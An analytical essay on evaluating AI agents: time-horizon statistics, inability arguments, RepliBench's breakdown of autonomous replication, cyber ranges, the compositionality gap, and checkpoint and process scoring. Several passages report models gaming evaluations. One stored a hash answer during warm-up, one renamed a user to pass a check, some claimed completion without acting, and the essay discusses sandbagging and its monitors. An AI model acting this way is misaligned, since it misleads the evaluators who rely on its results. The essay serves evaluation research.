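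In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the hazard rise or fall with time. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is lower. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, which seemed to show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

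Ord had already described another possible explanation in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose there are two kinds of task, each with its own constant hazard. The agent completes an hour's work with probability 0.9 on the easy kind and 0.1 on the hard kind. If half the tasks are of each kind, its average success rate is 0.50 for one-hour tasks, 0.41 for two-hour tasks and 0.33 for four-hour tasks. With only one kind of task and a constant hazard, the rates would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.06. The hazard appears to fall because most successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind.

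Repeated runs of the same task show that such differences between tasks are large. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, but METR found that it always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have had the same outcome on only about 3% of the tasks. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. That figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the time a person needs for a task determined the chance of success.

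When an agent succeeds on some runs of a task and fails on others, it has all the required skills but uses them unreliably. When it fails every time, it probably lacks something it needs, or the task is faulty. Repeated runs can't identify what is missing, but they distinguish occasional failure from consistent failure, which a single average combines.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used repeated runs to reconsider whether the hazard falls. He proved that a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task can produce the same overall curve, if the curve slopes as gently as most of those in METR's newer data. Under certain assumptions, pairs of runs can distinguish these three cases. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once at a task of length 2t. If it rises during a task, succeeding once at the longer task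 is less likely.

In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls. In the older of two data releases, the evidence favoured a rising hazard for all five leading models. This result is fragile, because in the newer release it held for three of the five leading models that allowed the most careful comparison, and for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Even where it holds, it may be because difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs, rather than because agents become more error-prone as they work. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Whether agents become more or less error-prone as they work remains unknown, so Ord's inference from the shape of the curve to the structure of the tasks is weak.

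### The measure in late 2026

By spring 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. It put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, and METR now labels the suite's measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR (2026) also warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

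Equal ratios on METR's chart don't represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The horizon is least certain at high reliability, and high reliability matters most for an agent whose work is one part of something larger. Ord noted that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data do not favour either curve. METR estimated that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty.

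Building longer tasks is also hard. In a discussion of the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher said a new task suite made with the research group Epoch was partly saturated before it was finished.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the feasible task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal usage data that real tasks are messier and that the ones agents can finish are much shorter.

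If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, a constant hazard (the same chance of failure in every hour of work) would imply that it gets through each hour's worth of work 98.3% of the time. But a model would have the same horizon if it always completed half of the week-long tasks and never completed the other half because it lacked something essential for them.

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A researcher uses this kind of judgment throughout a week-long project, but a model can evidently complete an automatically graded week-long task without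 enough judgment to design a useful evaluation.

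## What results on the parts say about the whole task

Tests of separate skills can give good evidence that an agent cannot do a whole task, but they give much weaker evidence that it can. An agent that cannot log in to a server cannot install a program on it. But an agent that passes separate tests of logging in, copying files and starting programs might still fail to set up a working service, because the tests left out something the job needs or because the steps are harder to do together.

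### The inability argument

Developers sometimes argue that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024, with offensive cyber capabilities as its example. When the evidence comes from component tests, the argument goes as follows:

1. Every way of doing the task requires component C.
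2. The test of C is no harder than C is in the real task.
3. The agent tried to pass the test.
4. The agent failed.
5. Therefore the agent cannot do the task.

Showing that an agent can do the whole task takes more evidence than showing that it can't, for which one failed component test can be enough. To show ability, the evaluator has to list every component, find that the agent passes a test of each one that is at least as hard as the real step, and show that the agent can combine them. Even a hundred passes don't establish ability if the list leaves out a component.

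Some common testing flaws also weaken claims that an agent can do a task more than claims that it can't. Evaluators often simplify tasks that would be dangerous or expensive to run for real. An agent that fails the simplified version will probably fail the real task too, but one that passes may still fail the real task. Cheating has a similar effect because it makes an agent look more capable than it is. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

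### RepliBench

AISI's benchmark *RepliBench* (2025), for example, tests the components of autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can spread across the internet. AISI ran the tests in a sandbox, simulating outside services where possible. It left end-to-end tests in realistic conditions for later because real systems are so complex.

To find the components, AISI adapted fault-tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out how a system could fail. The engineer starts with an unwanted event and splits it into the events that would bring it about. An "and" joins events that must all happen, and an "or" joins events of which one is enough. AISI put replication at the top and identified four capabilities that an agent would need:

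- obtaining model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- replicating onto new computers
- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power
- persistence, meaning keeping access to the new computers and staying out of human control

AISI split these further until it reached skills it could test, which produced 20 families of tasks with a total of 86 tasks (one passage of AISI's announcement gives 65).

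Of the seven models that AISI tested, the best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9. The measure was pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of independent attempts at a task has a 50% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Failing a task by this standard is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't do it than passing is that it can.

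The models did well on tasks with clearly defined interfaces, such as the websites of cloud computing providers. They struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments and to get past realistic protections on model weights, and they failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use. AISI concluded that, under its model of replication, an agent that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate autonomously, but it explicitly did not claim that an agent that passed them all could replicate.

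Scores have risen since. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were still better at getting computing power and money than at replicating onto new computers and keeping access to them. For an inability argument, those weaker results matter more than the 60% average, because an agent that lacks one required component cannot compensate by doing well at the others.

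### Where the argument can fail

An evaluator can show that every known route to a goal needs a certain component, but showing that no other route exists is much harder. When several routes are alternatives (an "or" in the fault tree), the evaluator has to show that the agent would fail at all of them. For example, AISI took models' failures on RepliBench's identity check as a sign that they would have trouble getting access to traditional financial systems "without human enablers", so the conclusion doesn't extend to an agent with a human accomplice.

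A mistake in AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, shows that designers can be wrong about what a task requires. The range's designers meant agents to start outside a simulated company network and break into its outer machines first. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a configuration error let agents reach the protected internal systems without doing so. If an agent had failed a separate test of breaking in from outside, an evaluator could have wrongly concluded that it had no chance on this range.

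A simplified test can still be harder than the real step in some respects, because it may limit the agent's computing budget, withhold a useful tool or reject a valid solution. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time at five of the six longest tasks in a suite of short cyber tasks. It did not always solve the sixth with the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), but it solved it every time without the limit.

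Evaluators can also misjudge difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular grouped the challenges by expected difficulty, but an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard. Experts' judgment that a component test is easier than the real step also deserves some doubt, since their predictions can be this far off for complete challenges.

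The premise that the agent tried is also hard to verify. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have completed a task without taking any action. Others noticed that their environment was simulated and refused to continue, or ignored subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Others submitted incomplete work or stopped early despite instructions not to. An automatic grader would record most of these cases as failures, although they don't show that the model lacked the skill.

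Reading the logs can reveal an obvious refusal, and repeated attempts can sometimes get around one. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to detect. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they do so spontaneously. AISI also tested monitors designed to detect sandbagging from a model's outputs or internal activity. Their accuracy fell when a larger model worked on a more complex task with tools, partly because honest mistakes are more common on hard tasks and can look like deliberate ones.

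Even a willing agent may underperform if the evaluator hasn't put enough work into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. AISI raised one model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of work on the scaffold. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A claim that an agent can't do a task should therefore specify the model, scaffold and budget.

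Such a claim can also go out of date quickly. AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially because better image-generation tools had come out since its tests. Results can also change between versions of the same model. An early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview never completed an AISI range called Cooling Tower, but a later checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

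### Bounds on joint success

Suppose a task has n required components and component i works in a share pᵢ of all runs. Without knowing how the failures overlap, we can say only that the success rate on the whole task lies within these limits:

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-(n-1)\right)\ \le\ P(\text{all } n \text{ work})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

If a task needs four components that each work 80% of the time, the agent's success rate on the whole task can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how the failures overlap. In 100 runs, each component fails 20 times. If all the failures fall in the same 20 runs, the agent completes the other 80. If no two components fail in the same run, the failures spoil 80 runs and the agent completes only 20. If the components fail independently, the success rate is about 41%.

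| Success rate of each of four components | Lowest possible rate for the whole | Rate if independent | Highest possible rate for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The upper limit expresses the inability argument as a number. If one required component works 5% of the time, the whole task succeeds at most 5% of the time, however good the other components are. The lower limit guarantees a minimum level of ability, but it quickly drops to zero as the number of components grows. To guarantee even a 50% success rate on a task with 32 required steps, the average step would have to work more than 98% of the time.

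If an agent has three ways to get something and each works 10% of the time, it could succeed up to 30% of the time by trying all three, provided they work on different occasions. Several poor results on alternative routes are therefore less reassuring than one poor result on a step that every route needs.

Small samples loosen the limits further. An agent that fails a test in all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. The evaluator could then conclude only that the agent would succeed at the whole task at most about a quarter of the time.

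All of this arithmetic concerns how often each component works during the whole task. An evaluator who has only scores from separate tests has to assume the components work as well together as they do alone.

### The compositionality gap

That assumption can fail even when a task has only two components, each a single fact. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked models in the GPT-3 family questions that required combining two facts. The models often got these questions wrong even when they answered correctly about each fact separately. The researchers called this the compositionality gap.

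Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested newer models on a wider range of tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. They measured how often a model got the combined question wrong even though it knew both parts, in this case who wrote the book and when that author was born. Averaged over four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it did not improve between the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

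The gap was smaller for models that reason in writing before they answer. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, it fell only from 41% to 31%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared results across all their tasks for one small model. How often the model answered both steps correctly on their own did not correlate with how often it got the combined answer right, so the component scores would not have helped predict which combinations it could manage.

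Part of the measured gap may come from unreliable knowledge rather than poor composition, because a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a fact as known only if the model answered consistently across several wordings. This excluded 15–44% of the cases that a simpler check accepted. Even with this check, three models that knew about the same share of the facts (88–90%) failed to combine two known facts in 0%, 12% and 47% of cases. There were only 17 to 25 cases per model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 0% and 47% is too large to be chance.

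All the models that Yu and colleagues could test on chains of about six facts failed at least two-thirds of the time. Extra training on chains of a given length helped a great deal at that length but much less at others. When the models were allowed to write out their reasoning, they corrected 70–75% of the failures, which suggests that they mostly struggled to combine the facts without writing anything down.

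Research on the inner workings of models supports the same conclusion. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes findings that a model may correctly retrieve the linking fact, such as the author's name, but not use it in later processing. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that making models larger doesn't solve the problem on its own, but that designs that pass information through the same layers repeatedly can do better.

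In many correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick could detect no sign that the model had worked out the intermediate fact. It seemed to go straight from the book to the birth year. This matters for the inability argument too, because a step that looks logically necessary to an evaluator may be one that the model skips.

These experiments tested models on short questions, and Yu and colleagues used models far smaller than today's best. An agent can write down each intermediate result and look it up later, so this particular difficulty is probably smaller for agents than the compositionality gap suggests. But a two-fact question specifies which facts to combine and in what order, whereas an agent on a long task usually has to work that out.

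### What a chain of steps adds

The probability of completing a series of steps is always the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given that the agent has completed the first, and so on:

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

Here Aᵢ means that the agent completes step i. A separate test of step i instead measures how often the agent completes it from a starting point that the evaluator has prepared. In a real chain, the agent starts from the state it left after the previous step, which changes the work in three ways.

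On a long task, an agent has to keep track of its own state. A short test puts the necessary information in the prompt, but on a long task the agent must have recorded that information and must remember that it did. The App Store agent's lost credentials were a failure of this kind.

An agent doing a whole task also has to choose the next step, whereas the title or instructions of a short test usually show which skill is needed. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could find DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, partly because they put the sequences together in the wrong order.

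Finally, an agent doing the whole task has to recover from its own mistakes. It has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which earlier step caused it, and repair the damage or find another way forward. By contrast, a failure in a set of short tests loses one mark and doesn't affect the next test.

A chain can also make steps easier. An agent that has spent hours exploring a system knows things about it that it could not have learned in a short test, and it can reuse tools it has already built. The success rate on the whole task can therefore be higher than an estimate based on the separate scores.

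Adding separate tests of planning, memory and recovery would help, but these skills matter most when a task is long enough for plans to go wrong and information to get lost. A good test of them therefore has to resemble the whole task that the component tests were supposed to replace.

### Short cyber tasks and full ranges

AISI has tested the same models on both kinds of task. Its narrow suite has 96 tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Their difficulty runs from beginner to expert level. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges that AISI also built. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

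Progress on the ranges was slow at first. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. On the industrial range, the most recent of the seven models compared averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Two months later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a model had completed the 32-step range for the first time. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level narrow tasks. It finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. On the industrial range, it got stuck in the office computer systems that come before the industrial equipment, so its failure to finish gave little information about its skill with industrial systems.

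AISI then compared a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. On the six longest narrow tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, both models succeeded almost every time. On the 32-step range, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3.

Ten runs of each model are too few to show that Mythos Preview is better at chaining steps together. Its higher success rate on the range might suggest this, since the two models did about equally well on the parts. But if the models were equally good at the range, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). Mythos Preview would have needed nine successes against GPT-5.5's three to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. AISI would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting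 a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

Differences between checkpoints complicate the comparison further. The early version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, the same as GPT-5.5, and AISI identifies the newer checkpoint for the range results but not for the narrow scores. Still, near-perfect results on long narrow tasks can accompany failure in roughly half of the runs on a range. The range takes longer than any of the narrow tasks, so length alone might explain the difference.

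AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) also reports how open-weight models, which anyone can download, did on both narrow tasks and ranges. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the 32-step range. In both cases, an evaluator who relied on the narrow scores would have overestimated how well the model would do on the ranges.

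GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that the model could have stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain a long piece of work. AISI also treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task scores, because it has many narrow tasks and only a few ranges.

### GPT-6 Astra at three levels

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on short tasks, multi-stage scenarios and the real systems in FrontierCyber, which have no planted weaknesses. In the scenarios, an agent must carry out a whole operation, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures. AISI tested the same two models on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no planted route to the goal.

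| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Challenges on real systems | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| AISI's Zero Energy range | No successful runs | All 11 completed runs |

The models differ much more on the longer, more realistic tests than on the short ones. GPT-6 Astra may be better at planning and recovery, but a small difference in reliability per step could also have compounded. Over ten independent steps, success rates of 85% and 94% per step become 20% and 54% for the whole task. Irregular's results fit either explanation. Short tests that a model nearly always passes are also too easy to show how much it has improved.

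The evasion scores show how a result on a whole task can correct an inability argument. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about half of its attempts to evade detection in Irregular's tests. If a task required such evasion, this rate would limit success on the whole task to about half. But the model succeeded in 59% of the scenarios and in every completed run on Zero Energy, which had automated protection on its computers. Those tasks either did not require evasion as difficult as Irregular's tests did or gave the model enough chances to retry.

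AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and had a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes out of 12 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

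The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An evaluator who had listed the task's components in advance, based on those ranges, might well have left out original research. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders tried to stop them, so the results don't show what the models could do against a well-staffed security team.

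AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the results would show how much of the difficulty lies in the first step, which the configuration error let the models skip.

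## Scoring the steps inside a long run

A long run contains much more information than its final result. Evaluators can give credit for intermediate results, calculate statistics from the agent's successive attempts, or read the log to find out where the run went wrong. Because the agent does the whole task, evaluators don't have to assume that its skills work as well together as they do in separate tests. But evaluators still have to decide what counts as a step and what caused a failure.

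### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is an intermediate result that earns credit of its own. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, used checkpoints in 175 tasks set in a simulated software company. The agent has a code repository, shared documents, a project tracker and a chat service on which language models play its colleagues. Each checkpoint is worth a number of points, and a program checks whether the agent has reached it, with help from a language model in 51 of the tasks. The score for a task is:

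$$S = 0.5\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5\cdot F$$

Here F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

In one task, the agent has to move unfinished work to the next planning cycle (2 points), notify the people responsible (1), download a program and measure how much of its code the tests cover (2), share a report (2), and revise the report after feedback from a simulated manager (1). In Xu and colleagues' example, an agent completes the first two steps and downloads the program, but fails to run the measurement and gets no further. It earns 4 of the 8 points and a score of 0.25, whereas a pass-or-fail grader would give it 0. The zero for the report is weak evidence about how well the agent writes reports, because the agent had no measurements to report.

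The bonus for finishing makes the last point worth much more than the others. An agent with 7 of the 8 points scores 0.44, and one with all 8 scores 1. It helps to know the completion rate as well as the average score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 26% of the points on the tasks it didn't complete. An evaluator has to look at the separate checkpoints to find out which points those were.

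Checkpoints often assume one route to the goal. One task in TheAgentCompany asks for a summary of project statistics and gives a point for visiting the project tracker's analytics page. An agent that calculated the same statistics from the underlying data might never visit that page. Xu and colleagues partly address this by giving full credit for a correct final product when a grader has misjudged an intermediate step. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) lets agents reach checkpoints in any order, and on some tasks a correct final file also earns credit for earlier steps, such as reading the input data.

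These rules make the total fairer but the checkpoints less informative. If an agent gets credit for a step because the final product is correct, that credit is not separate evidence that it did the step. An evaluator who wants to assess component capabilities should keep the original checkpoint results alongside the adjusted score.

Agents can also reach a checkpoint in the wrong way. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't find the right person to ask on the chat service, so it renamed another user to match that person's name. A program that checked only the recipient's name would have counted this as contacting the right colleague.

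### Rubrics and their weights

A rubric lists the requirements that a piece of work should meet. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to grade agents that had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the whole replication and branches into the paper's main contributions, then narrower results, and finally requirements that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the replicated paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper.

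Each leaf is a pass or a fail, and belongs to one of three types:

- Code Development: the code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution: a particular part of the code ran when the graders started it on a fresh computer.
- Result Match: the output reproduces a particular finding of the paper.

A branch's score is the average of the scores below it, weighted by importance rather than difficulty, so an agent that scores 50% hasn't necessarily overcome half of the difficulty. It may have written nearly all the code without reproducing any findings, or fully reproduced half of them.

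Suppose two agents attempt the same replication and meet these shares of the requirements:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Code written correctly | 90% | 60% |
| Code runs | 60% | 50% |
| Results match | 10% | 40% |
| Score with weights 3, 1, 1 | 68% | 54% |
| Score with weights 1, 1, 3 | 36% | 46% |

Agent A wins if code has three times the weight of results, and agent B wins if the weights are reversed. With equal weights, A leads by 53% to 50%. Both rankings are reasonable, because someone who wants draft code would choose A, and someone who wants to know whether a finding holds up would choose B. A ranking holds under any weights only when one agent does at least as well as the other on every requirement. The three separate scores show what each agent is good at better than the total does.

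PaperBench also has a cheaper version that grades only the Code Development leaves. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold. o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so writing code that looked right only roughly predicted how much of a paper it would replicate.

A language model graded the replications, because an expert would have needed tens of hours for each. On a set of replications that people had also graded, the grader that Starace and colleagues chose was right about 83% of the leaves, or individual requirements. Mistakes in both directions don't necessarily cancel out. If all requirements have equal weight and the grader is wrong about 17% of those met and 17% of those unmet, a replication that meets 20% of them will score about 30%, and one that meets 80% will score about 70%. The two replications will still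 be ranked correctly, but the difference between their scores will be about a third smaller than it should be.

Rubrics may still be better than an overall impression. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) reports that in Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, rubric scores agreed more closely with human graders than a single judgment of the whole log did.

### Measuring the process

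Checkpoints and rubrics have to be written separately for each task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, instead calculated the same three measures for every task from the record of an agent's attempts. They ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, for 756 runs in total. Each task gives the agent a working but deliberately poor solution, such as a slow program, and 2 to 12 hours to improve it as far as it can. An automatic verifier scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. All the models used the same scaffold, Claude Code. Li and colleagues told the agents to save a version after every round of work and to keep a journal, which made the runs easier to analyse but may also have helped the agents remember what they had tried.

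Solution Framing is meant to measure whether the agent chooses good directions early. It uses the running best, hᵢ, which is the highest score among the first i versions:

$$C_1=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}h_i+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=6}^{10}h_i+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=11}^{20}h_i\right)$$

If a run has fewer than 20 versions, its last running best fills the remaining places. An early success counts for more because it also raises every later term.

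Execution is the average credit for each version after the starting one. A version that doesn't run, or that fails a correctness check, gets 0. A working version gets 1, reduced by 15% if the agent had one failed build on the way and by up to 50% if it had four or more. (A build turns source code into a program that can run.)

Feedback Control is the average of retention and recovery, or retention alone if the score never dropped. Retention is the final score divided by the highest score in the run. For each drop of more than 0.01, recovery is the share of the loss that the agent regained, divided by the number of versions it needed. Extra trials between saved versions reduce recovery further.

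Suppose the starting version scores 0 and the next four score 0.50, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. Solution Framing is 0.54. If all four versions work but one took two failed builds, Execution is 0.93. The agent kept its best result, so retention is 1. It needed two more versions to make up for the drop to 0.40, so if it made no extra trials, recovery is 0.5 and Feedback Control is 0.75.

### Two models with similar outcomes

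Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average final score, 0.739, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the lowest, 0.502. When Li and colleagues counted only the best of each model's three attempts at a task, the gap fell from 0.237 to 0.122. Much of the difference between models therefore came from how consistently they found good solutions. Changing the scaffold also affected consistency more than peak performance. Kimi K2.7 Code's average rose by 0.055 in its developer's scaffold, but no model's best-of-three score varied by more than 0.035 between scaffolds.

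GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended up with almost the same average score:

| Average over all tasks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution Framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback Control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Versions evaluated in each run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| First version's score as a share of the best | 45% | 84% |
| Share of the best score kept at the end | 96% | 99% |
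| Recovery after a drop | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Going by the names of the measures, GPT-5.5 is better at carrying out its ideas and Gemini is better at responding to feedback. The build records support the first claim, since Gemini had build errors in 17.6% of its rounds, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.5.

The second claim is doubtful. Gemini produced few versions, so its score had few chances to drop. When it did drop, Gemini recovered less well than GPT-5.5. Its high Feedback Control score comes mainly from keeping the score it had already reached, and Li and colleagues caution that a short run can do well on this measure without showing any ability to recover.

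Gemini and GPT-5.5 behaved differently even on Solution Framing, where their scores were identical. Gemini's first version was usually close to the best it would achieve, while GPT-5.5 started lower and improved over many rounds. A developer might want Gemini to keep working for longer and GPT-5.5 to choose a better starting point, but could not tell this from the scores.

### How independent the measures are

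Solution Framing uses the same verifier scores as the outcome, so it can't independently explain the outcome. An agent that has an excellent idea but implements it badly gets a low framing score, because the verifier scores only the program. Any correlation between Solution Framing and the final score is therefore partly built in, and can't show that good framing causes good results.

Feedback Control overlaps with the outcome too, since a run's final score is its highest score multiplied by the share of that score the agent kept. The measure still helps show where an agent lost points. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher average peak than LongCat 2.0 (0.623 versus 0.575), but it kept only about 80% of its peak and finished behind LongCat. DeepSeek's low final score was due largely to losing good solutions it had found.

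Another experiment supports this diagnosis. Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from one task, then gave it those lessons for other tasks of the same type. DeepSeek's lessons emphasised checking its work and going back to an earlier version when something went wrong. With them, its average score on 19 tasks rose by 0.093, the largest gain of any model, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. The lessons may have helped in other ways, but the experiment is better evidence for the diagnosis than the Feedback Control score alone.

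Experience didn't always help, and Gemini's average fell slightly when it used its own lessons. In one of these tasks, Gemini had to speed up a standard calculation called SHA-256. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, so its score rose sharply although the calculation was no faster. Solution Framing would count this trick as a good direction because it uses only the verifier's score.

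To find out how often agents did something new, Li and colleagues took the best of the three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them into eight categories, and people then reviewed every solution it had classed as a novel approach. They confirmed only three. Another 111 solutions combined several established techniques, and 16 exploited shortcuts in the evaluation. Because people reviewed only the solutions classed as novel, they could have missed new ideas that the model put in another category. The sample also left out any new ideas in lower-scoring runs. Even so, the low count makes it hard to treat a high Solution Framing score as a sign of originality.

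### Naming the failure

Log analysis can cover mistakes that don't affect any intermediate score, and one way to do this is to sort failures into types. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure in systems where several agents work together. The types fall under three headings: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. They include repeating steps, losing the history of the conversation, and doing something that doesn't match the agent's stated reasoning.

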